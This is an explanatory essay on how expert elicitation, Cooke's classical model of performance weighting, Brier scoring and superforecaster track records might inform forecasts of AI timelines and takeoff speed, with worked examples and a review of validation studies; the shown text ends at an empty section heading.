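# Expert elicitation and track records as guides to AI timelines and takeoff speed

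## What is being forecast, and what would it mean to weight the forecasters?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the work of developing AI. People who forecast timelines can at least use trends and check earlier forecasts whose dates have passed. There is much less evidence about takeoff speed, because nobody has yet seen AI systems take over their own development, so forecasters rely on expert judgement and on models with partly guessed inputs.

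Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and public health officials also need numbers that nobody can measure in time, and over some fifty years they have developed procedures for getting them from experts. Some of them also test the experts on questions with known answers. That gives each expert a track record, meaning a set of dated forecasts scored against what happened. A natural way to apply this to AI is to find out who has been right so far and give their views on takeoff more weight.

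### Three targets

The easiest target to picture is the date a capability arrives. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI) (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Superforecasters are people who ranked near the top in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

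The date at which AI systems take over AI research is a separate forecast, because a system might design experiments and write training code without being able to do a lawyer's job. Research could therefore be automated well before other work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, forecasts this date for AI research and development (R&D) in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a more elaborate simulation, divides the same automation into two milestones, first an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and later one that also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments.

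Takeoff speed varies across the AI Futures Project's simulations. In some, going from fully automated research to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) takes months. In others, the acceleration fades and progress has to wait for more computing power.

Two people can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree widely about takeoff speed. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AGI to arrive and AI systems to take over AI research in 2035. Both think the next doubling of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, will then take one year. Ana thinks each further doubling will take 0.7 times as long as the one before. Ben thinks each will take 1.2 times as long, because good ideas get harder to find. Five doublings would take 2.8 years if Ana is right and 7.4 years if Ben is, and ten would take 3.2 and 26 years respectively.

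Ana's and Ben's factors are roughly those of two successive models from the same group. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model used about 0.7, and its December 2025 model used 1.2 in the median case, counting only improvements in research taste. The newer model also includes growing computing power, so it predicts faster takeoffs than Ben's arithmetic does. If AGI arrives in 2035, Ana and Ben will both have excellent records on timelines, but those records won't help us choose between their takeoff forecasts.

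The targets may still be related. In the simulations in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), takeoff tends to be faster if AGI is easier to build, which would also bring it sooner. The AI Futures Model has a similar link, but Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, doubts the link because if AGI comes late, a huge stock of computing power will already exist, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

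Writers also measure takeoff differently, so a forecast of "slow takeoff" means little unless the forecaster defines it. Davidson counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median result was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts at about the point where Davidson stops, and measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

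### Effective compute

Forecasting takeoff speed requires a unit of AI progress. Test scores work poorly over long periods because a test that is hard for today's models may be trivial for their successors. Many forecasters instead use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms are twice as efficient (they need half the computing power for the same result), effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

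The question of whether AI progress will triple in speed is vague, but it can be settled if progress is measured in effective compute. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a small group whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out that the unit has a weakness, because "the same result" presupposes some measure of ability on which two models can be equal. METR's solution was to imagine a panel of experts who compare the models' economic value, so even the unit depends on judgement.

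### Asking experts properly

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts to express their judgements and uncertainty as probabilities or ranges. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, stresses that the judgements should be carefully reasoned and within the experts' own domain. According to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, analysts usually define the questions, test them on a few people, train the experts in stating probabilities, interview them, give them feedback, and document the process. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a middle value, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

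The method suits some questions better than others. Colson and Cooke's example of an ideal subject is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which could be measured in theory but not in practice. The speed of light doesn't need a panel because it can be measured in practice, and the behaviour of a god is unsuitable because it can't be measured even in theory. They also warn that there may be no predictive expertise to elicit when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Takeoff speed seems somewhat like the toxicity case, but it also depends on what companies and governments decide. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) adds that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research and should build on the best research available.

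An opinion poll is looser than an elicitation. It puts short questions to many people, usually without training them or probing their reasons, and reports the spread of answers. Small changes in wording can then change the answers a great deal. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question, as the AI Futures Project reports it, was about all human occupations becoming "fully automatable", so it too concerned what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Machines that outperform humans at every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the two medians are 69 years apart. Someone running an elicitation would have tried to find out what the respondents took each question to mean before anyone gave a number.

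A trend can be extrapolated without a panel of experts, but someone still has to judge whether its causes will last. METR found that the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in computing power as the main cause of this trend. It calculates that if that growth slows as OpenAI projects, AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

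Elicitations also differ in whether the experts interact. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons, the organisers share these with the whole group, and everyone may revise over several rounds. The organisers hope the group will move towards agreement, but Colson and Cooke caution that methods built on group interaction can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics.

### Scoring forecasters

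Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Ranges can be checked the same way. If an expert gives ten ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing the truth, about one should miss. Colson and Cooke calculate that a perfectly calibrated expert would still miss three or more times in 7% of such tests, so three misses don't prove poor calibration.

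If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones. For a set of yes/no questions, it is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers "50%" gets 0.25.

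Here are Ana and Ben on three invented questions about the coming year.

| Question | Answer | Ana | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will any AI model pass a certain coding test? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will a certain company release a new model by March? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will the largest known training run double in size? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
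| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.097** | | **0.218** |

Ben came closer than Ana on two of the three questions, but his score is still more than twice hers because squaring heavily penalizes a confident miss. Real gaps tend to be smaller. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on a Forecasting Research Institute leaderboard. Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are easier.

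### Weighting them

In expert elicitation, the three questions in the table are called seed questions or calibration questions. A seed question comes from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answer when they respond, but analysts can use it to score them once it is known. The target question is the one somebody wants answered, and usually nobody can check its answer in time.

Let the target question be whether AI progress will triple in speed within two years of AI systems taking over AI research. Ana says 60% and Ben says 20%. Equal weighting averages all forecasts with the same weight, which gives 40%. Performance weighting gives more weight to people who did better on the seed questions. If Ana's answer counts three times as much as Ben's, the combined forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. (The three-to-one ratio is arbitrary here. Roger Cooke's classical model, the best-known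 method of this kind, has a formula for the weights.)

Weights matter only to the extent that forecasters disagree, and on AI they disagree a good deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

### Three steps from a record to takeoff

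Nobody can score Ana and Ben on takeoff before it happens. Anyone who prefers Ana because of her record has to assume that her skill carries over from one question to another, from one subject to another, and from forecasts over months to forecasts over years. Losses at these steps compound, so if the correlation were 0.6 at each step, and nothing else linked her record to her accuracy on takeoff, the overall correlation would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

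Ana's whole lead comes from one bad miss by Ben. Someone in any group will score highest, if only by luck, so a track record is informative only if the people who do well on one set of questions also do well on the next. Forecasting tournaments on current events can check this with thousands of participants over several years. Scientific panels have nothing comparable, as Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* explains, so analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

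In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which followed a round of questions in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute said it looked forward to finding the panellists who were most accurate on questions such as coding-test scores and seeing what they believe about other topics. Those beliefs are worth knowing if the same skill is needed for both. But a person can predict test scores well by following release schedules and noticing how quickly models master new tests, whereas Ana and Ben disagree about whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Geopolitical forecasting is even further from that dispute. Colson and Cooke rule out almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, as seed questions. For takeoff, it is difficult to find seed questions that are close enough to the subject and still have answers.

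Most scored forecasts resolve within a year or so, while a takeoff forecast may take a decade. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute treats as an open question whether short-run accuracy predicts accuracy even five to eight years out, and hopes to answer it as its 2030 questions resolve. Sarma and colleagues suggest that short-term skill may not transfer to long horizons, citing a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. They may be right, but the disagreement is weak evidence for that. At least one group's probabilities must be well off, but that group could as easily be the specialists as the superforecasters with their good short-run records.

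## How does the classical model turn test answers into weights, and does it work?

The classical model weights experts by their answers to seed questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed it in the late 1980s. It is named after classical statistics because the analyst treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis to test against the known answers.

Most users of the classical model have had to plan for dangers that nobody could measure in advance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists applications to nuclear safety in the 1990s, food-borne disease for the World Health Organization, and the melting of ice sheets. Officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on the method during a volcanic eruption that began in 1995. Smaller panels have estimated the risk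 of falling off a ladder and the chance that Asian carp will settle in Lake Erie.

### From ranges to weights

For every seed and target question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the expected shares of true answers in the bins, from lowest to highest, are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

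Once the answers are known, the analyst counts how many fell into each bin and divides by the number of seed questions, N. That gives the observed shares, s. The distance between s and p is their relative entropy:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. I is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows the more they differ. The analyst then calculates 2N × I and finds the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom (three because the fourth share follows from the others) would be at least that large. This probability is the expert's statistical accuracy score, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert's shares would match the expected ones at least as poorly by chance alone.

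Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. Ana's bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. Ben's contain 4, 2, 1 and 3, so seven answers lie outside ranges that should have missed only about one. For Ana:

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444

Multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable exceeds 0.89 with probability 0.83. Ben's I is 1.057, which gives 21.1 and a probability of about 0.0001. A perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as Ben in about one test in ten thousand. The same calculation for other results shows how steeply the score falls.

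| True answers in the four bins | Answers outside the 90% range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Ana) | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 (Ben) | 7 | 0.0001 |

Ana's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions. A score of 1 is impossible because it would require half an answer to fall in each outer bin. An expert whose ranges contain every answer gets only 0.55, because those ranges are probably too wide.

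Still, 0.55 is a respectable score, and an expert could get it with ranges too wide to be of any use. The analyst therefore also scores information, meaning how concentrated the expert's probabilities are. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers every expert's range and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is again a relative entropy, this time between the expert's distribution and one that spreads probability evenly over the whole interval:

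Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the interval that the four bins take up. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples for percentages, where the interval is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Halving the range, to 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.14. A wide range can also score well if it is lopsided. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

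An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by average information. If Ana's typical range is 30 to 70 and Ben's is 40 to 60, her product is 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 and his is 0.0001 × 1.14, or about 0.0001. Ana gets roughly 4,000 times Ben's weight, even though his ranges are twice as informative. In practice, information only matters between experts of similar accuracy, because accuracy varies so much more than information does. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies in which the best expert on a panel typically had an accuracy score 890,000 times that of the worst.

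The model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. The analyst tries every cutoff that would change who is included, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the combination with the highest product of accuracy and information. Cooke and Goossens (2008) report in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that a single expert received all the weight in 15 of 45 panels.

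The final forecast for a target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, whereas averaging the distributions puts half the probability near each expert's range.

Analysts normally use the method for quantities, not yes/no questions. To weight Ana and Ben this way, an analyst would have to ask them how many times faster AI progress will be two years after AI systems take over AI research, and get three percentiles from each.

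### How much ten questions can reveal

With only ten questions, luck can greatly affect an expert's score. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher accuracy score in 24% of tests with five seed questions and in 14% of tests with ten. Twenty questions are enough to tell the two apart fairly reliably. If the overconfident expert's ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, even fifty questions are too few to do so.

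The bins can also produce odd results. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions and differed only in four of their medians. One expert got those four medians exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling in the bin below the median, so this expert's bins held 1, 6, 2 and 1 answers, and the accuracy score was 0.39. The other expert, who had no exact hits, scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good and giving little importance to differences between good scores. The formula for the weights still counts those differences in full, and would give the second expert about twice the weight of the first.

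Hanea and Nane find that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with ten test questions. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane prefer at least fifteen when the panel has a full day and no more than 35 target questions.

This problem is less serious because experts differ so much in accuracy. Cooke and colleagues find that about three-quarters of 530 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Most of these specialists gave ranges that were clearly wrong on questions from their own field. Although a short test can't rank the good experts against each other, it can often separate them from colleagues like Ben.

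### Tests on held-out questions

Weights chosen to do well on a set of questions will usually do well on that set. When Colson and Cooke scored performance weighting and equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 studies. A fairer test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest.

Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight. For each choice, they weighted the experts by their answers to the eight questions, combined the experts' forecasts for the other two, and scored the combination. They scored an equally weighted combination on the same two questions, then averaged each method's scores over all 45 choices. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good,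 it would win at least 26 less than once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted score was typically 3.4 times the equally weighted one on the questions that had set the weights, but only about 1.4 times on held-out questions.

Cooke and colleagues later applied the same test to 49 studies, including those 33, and performance weighting was ahead in 42.

Performance weighting's advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, it scored lower on statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 in the 49 studies against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. Equal weighting combines many experts who disagree, so it tends to produce wide ranges that seldom miss the true value. In Colson and Cooke's studies, performance weighting was about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide.

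Whether that is a good trade depends on what the forecast is for. An engineer choosing the height of a dike may prefer wide ranges to occasional nasty surprises, but a planner choosing between two policies may find the ranges too wide to favor either. The gap between 0.43 and 0.54 is small compared with the differences between experts, which are often factors of thousands. Cooke and Goossens themselves see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the result is acceptably calibrated.

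These tests use the classical model's own scores, so a critic might say that the method does well only by its own standard. A simpler measure is the distance between the median forecast and the truth. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 mostly older studies, which produced 75 million held-out predictions. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of them. The predictions overlap heavily, so they aren't 75 million separate pieces of evidence. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference between the two methods on this measure.

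Asking for ranges may help more than weighting does. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single best estimate for 570 seed questions. A plain average of the experts' medians had errors typically 1.46 times as large as those of the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as those of the median of the performance-weighted one. By these figures, performance weighting improved on equal weighting by a factor of only about 1.13, even on the questions used to set the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

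Performance weighting also works much better for some panels than for others. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the ratio of its held-out score to that of equal weighting ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5. The number of experts and the number of seed questions explained almost none of this variation. The accuracy of the best expert mattered most. Weighting can't help much if nobody on the panel deserves a high weight. Cooke gives the example of a medical panel of eight experts who all scored poorly. With only one or two seed questions to set the weights, somebody could get lucky, receive most of the weight and then do badly on the remaining questions.

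Weights can be unstable even in larger studies. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Cooke and colleagues found that eight experts received weight under at least one of these choices, and that seven of the eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the questions chosen. They conclude that such tests support the method in general but not the particular weights a study uses.

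### Scrambling the experts' answers

The top scorers on a panel may just have been lucky, less tired, or given questions that suited them. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the experts.

With a panel of 15 experts and ten seed questions, a computer can build an artificial expert by picking, for each question, the answer of a randomly chosen panel member. It builds a second from the remaining answers, and continues until it has 15 artificial experts who together hold exactly the original answers. Equal weighting would produce the same forecast as before. But if one real expert answered nearly every question well, those good answers are now scattered among the artificial experts.

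Shuffling the answers among the experts changes the scores if skill is consistent. A real panel may have three experts who rarely miss and twelve who miss constantly. After shuffling, everyone misses fairly often, and nearly everyone scores badly because the accuracy score falls so steeply as misses increase. The real panel's average score should then be higher than that of most shuffled panels. If the differences between the experts were only luck, the real panel should look like any shuffled one.

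Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels a thousand times. If only luck separated the experts' scores, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten the scrambled median in about half the panels, but it did so in 42. It should have ranked in the top 5% in two or three panels, but it did in 20. Other measures, such as the best score on the panel and the spread of scores, gave similar results. The researchers estimate that luck alone might still explain the results in about a fifth of the panels.

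This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at giving ranges, at least within one set of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weighting, but the differences could be real and still be too hard to identify from ten answers. The held-out tests are needed to check whether ten answers are enough. Scrambling also can't distinguish a lasting lack of skill from a problem that affected only one session. An expert who was ill, or who misunderstood what a 5th percentile is, would do badly throughout the session and look just like someone with no skill.

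### Clemen's two questions

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, doubted whether experts have an incentive to report what they really believe about each variable, and whether the weights do well on questions that weren't used to set them.

Cooke proved that over a large number of questions, experts maximize their expected weight by stating their true beliefs. The proof depends partly on the cutoff. But the result applies to whole sets of answers over the long run, and it doesn't guarantee honesty on every question in a short test. In the table of accuracy scores above, an expert who almost knew all ten answers could get at most 0.55 by giving honest narrow ranges around them, but could get 0.83 by deliberately missing two, though few experts know enough to do this.

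An alternative is to score each answer separately and add up the scores, as the Brier score does. Under that rule, a forecaster can't expect to gain by answering any single question dishonestly. Cooke objects that it can rank a badly calibrated forecaster above a perfectly calibrated one. In his example, two forecasters give chances of rain for 1,000 days, and each forecasts 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The first has a Brier score of 0.168 and the second has 0.083, which is much better because lower scores mean less error.

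I would take an umbrella on the second forecaster's advice, and so would most people, so the example doesn't settle which score is better.

The second forecaster is more useful to anyone who knows from the record that "55%" means certain rain. In a safety study, however, analysts calculate risk directly from the stated probabilities, so it matters more that those probabilities are correct without adjustment.

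To answer his second question, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would still do at least that well about 21% of the time, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting, because it removes evidence against the experts who got that question wrong. His 2013 chapter shows this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining five heads and four tails favour the first expert by four to one, and the forecast for heads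 becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. This forecast gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. The same thing happens in reverse when a head is removed. Over ten tosses, the weighted forecast looks about a hundred times worse than the 50% forecast, although the two forecasts would be identical for new tosses.

Cooke then tried a different split on 13 studies that each had at least 16 seed questions. He divided each study's questions into halves, then used each half to set weights and the other to test them. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 runs. Twenty or more wins would happen by chance about 0.5% of the time if the runs were independent, but the two runs from each study share the same experts.

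Later researchers did not all agree. Lin and Cheng, who also left out one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies but later found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke complain that different teams' programs gave inconsistent results for the same data. They corrected some errors in Eggstaff's program, checked that it matched the standard software, and then used it. The main tests gave the following results.

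| Test | Questions used to set the weights | Performance weighting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 runs |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani | Every possible selection | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% | 42 of 49 studies |

The rows overlap, so their totals can't be added. Cooke and his collaborators also ran several of the tests, though the data are public. Even so, the last three rows are hard to explain by luck. Clemen was right to ask for this kind of evidence, and it now favours performance weighting by a moderate margin.

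### Do seed questions measure the right thing?

Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because a reliable and valid measure of substantive expertise is so difficult to construct. An expert might know a great deal about volcanoes but be poor at choosing percentiles, or the other way round.

In a reply with the same title as Bolger and Rowe's *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objected that their evaluation made no use of extensive public data on how experts had performed. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could determine whether unequal weights are useful.

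The two sides are partly talking about different things. The classical model is meant to measure how well people express what they know and don't know as probabilities, not how much they know. Cooke and Goossens remark that the people with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes not the best at this. The held-out tests show that this ability carries over from some seed questions to others, but they can't show that it carries over to the target questions. That is the part of Bolger and Rowe's objection that the public data leave unresolved.

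Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of their reservations about seed questions but rejected the idea that policymakers need a single combined answer. This objection applies to Ana and Ben, because a weighted average of their forecasts may hide the disagreement that a policymaker most needs to know about.

### When somebody could check the targets

Researchers can rarely observe the targets, so nearly all the validation described above compares the same experts' answers to two groups of seed questions. Both groups covered the same subject, and the experts usually answered them on the same day.

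Cooke and Goossens describe one exception, in which three portfolio managers and two risk analysts at a Dutch investment firm forecast office rents. The 16 seed questions were about published rent indices in large cities, and the 15 targets were rents for the firm's own properties, which were known a year later. In Cooke's half-and-half test, the first half of this study appears to consist of the 16 indices, and the second half of the 15 rents. Weights from the first half scored 0.35 for accuracy on the second, against 0.18 for equal weights, and were four times as informative. So the weights did work on the real targets, but this was one panel of five people, and the targets were closely related to the seed questions and only a year away.

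Another financial panel forecast the next morning's opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange, so the seeds and targets were the same. The experts had an excellent accuracy score of 0.95, but they could not beat a simple forecast from historical averages, because the previous day's closing price already reflected whatever they knew. A high accuracy score in the classical model shows that an expert's ranges reflect their uncertainty well, but not that the expert knows anything a simple trend would miss.

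Seed questions can also turn out to be poor tests. A panel on space debris had to estimate how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, while the target questions were about debris over the following ten years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed that the number had been growing, but it had varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens judged the seed questions a failure because the experts had no relevant knowledge. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts did so badly that every combination had an accuracy score of about 0.0001, and a second look at the data gave no satisfactory explanation.

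Some direct evidence suggests that skill doesn't carry over when the task changes. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which performance on general-knowledge questions failed to predict performance in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. They therefore advise analysts to ask seed questions in exactly the same format as the targets, and to choose questions that require experts to combine several sources of uncertainty instead of recalling a fact.

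Even when seed and target questions have the same format, the targets may fall outside the conditions experts have seen. One Dutch panel judged the ratios between measured water levels and those a model predicted. The seed questions used measurements from floods about 2 metres above the normal level, while the target questions asked for the same ratios at more than 3.5 metres. An expert could understand ordinary floods very well and still be wrong about extreme ones if water behaves differently at that height. Adding more seed questions about 2-metre floods would not reveal the error.

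## What do forecasting records in other fields show?

Forecasting tournaments that run for several years can show whether the best forecaster one year is also the best the next. Other researchers have checked old technology forecasts against what happened and, in energy, compared experts' cost forecasts with the predictions of a simple trend line.

### Do good forecasters stay good?

The best-known forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported five university teams that competed to predict world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, on subjects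 including pandemics, changes of leader, international negotiations and economic shifts. In September 2011, for example, the volunteers had to predict who would be inaugurated as president of Russia about eight months later. Few questions were about events much more than a year away.

At the end of each year, the project picked the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Those who had done well by luck should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that this didn't happen in either of two successive years. The superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions and many topics.

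Part of the reason may be that superforecasters were put in elite teams. They had better colleagues in the second year than in the first, which would have helped to hide any fall caused by luck running out. The 2015 paper lists better working environments as one of four explanations, along with ability, task-specific skills, and motivation. It concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

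AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between performance in one year and the next across the whole pool of forecasters. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A year later, they should average about 0.65 × 2.4 = 1.6 standard deviations above it, which is still better than about 94% of participants. So a good record on a few hundred geopolitical questions is a useful guide to performance on the next few hundred, even though the leaders lose roughly a third of their advantage.

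Forecasting skill has several components, some of which would help more than others in predicting takeoff. Mellers and colleagues found that better forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics, and were more willing to look for evidence against their own views. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. On a question about Russia, someone who checks the news every week will tend to beat an equally clever person who answers once and never returns to the question. Frequent updating is less useful when little relevant news arrives, as with a forecast of what AI systems will do after they take over AI research.

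Superforecasters could also make fine distinctions between probabilities. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate, so the difference between, say, 63% and 60% was informative. Nobody has shown similar precision in forecasts ten years ahead.

The project also combined forecasts in a way that resembles performance weighting. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had better records or put in more effort, and then made the combined forecast more extreme. Suppose three people with equal weight give an event chances of 70%, 80% and 90%. Their odds are 2.33, 4 and 9 to 1, with a geometric mean of 4.4 to 1, or 81%. The project would then raise these odds to a power estimated from past results. With a power of 1.5, they become 9.2 to 1, or 90%. The reasoning is that each person may know something the others don't, so the group has more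 evidence than any one member and should be more confident. If all three rely on the same evidence, such as a single newspaper article, the adjustment will make the combined forecast overconfident.

Mellers and colleagues report that this method beat a plain average of forecasts from a control group by as much as 60%. The project's volunteers also had training and teammates, so the formula probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

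Finding superforecasters takes a lot of data. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, then picking the top 2%. They point out that this is impossible when questions take many years to resolve. It would also be hard in a field with only a few hundred specialists, since the top 2% of 300 people is six.

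### Crowds and calibration

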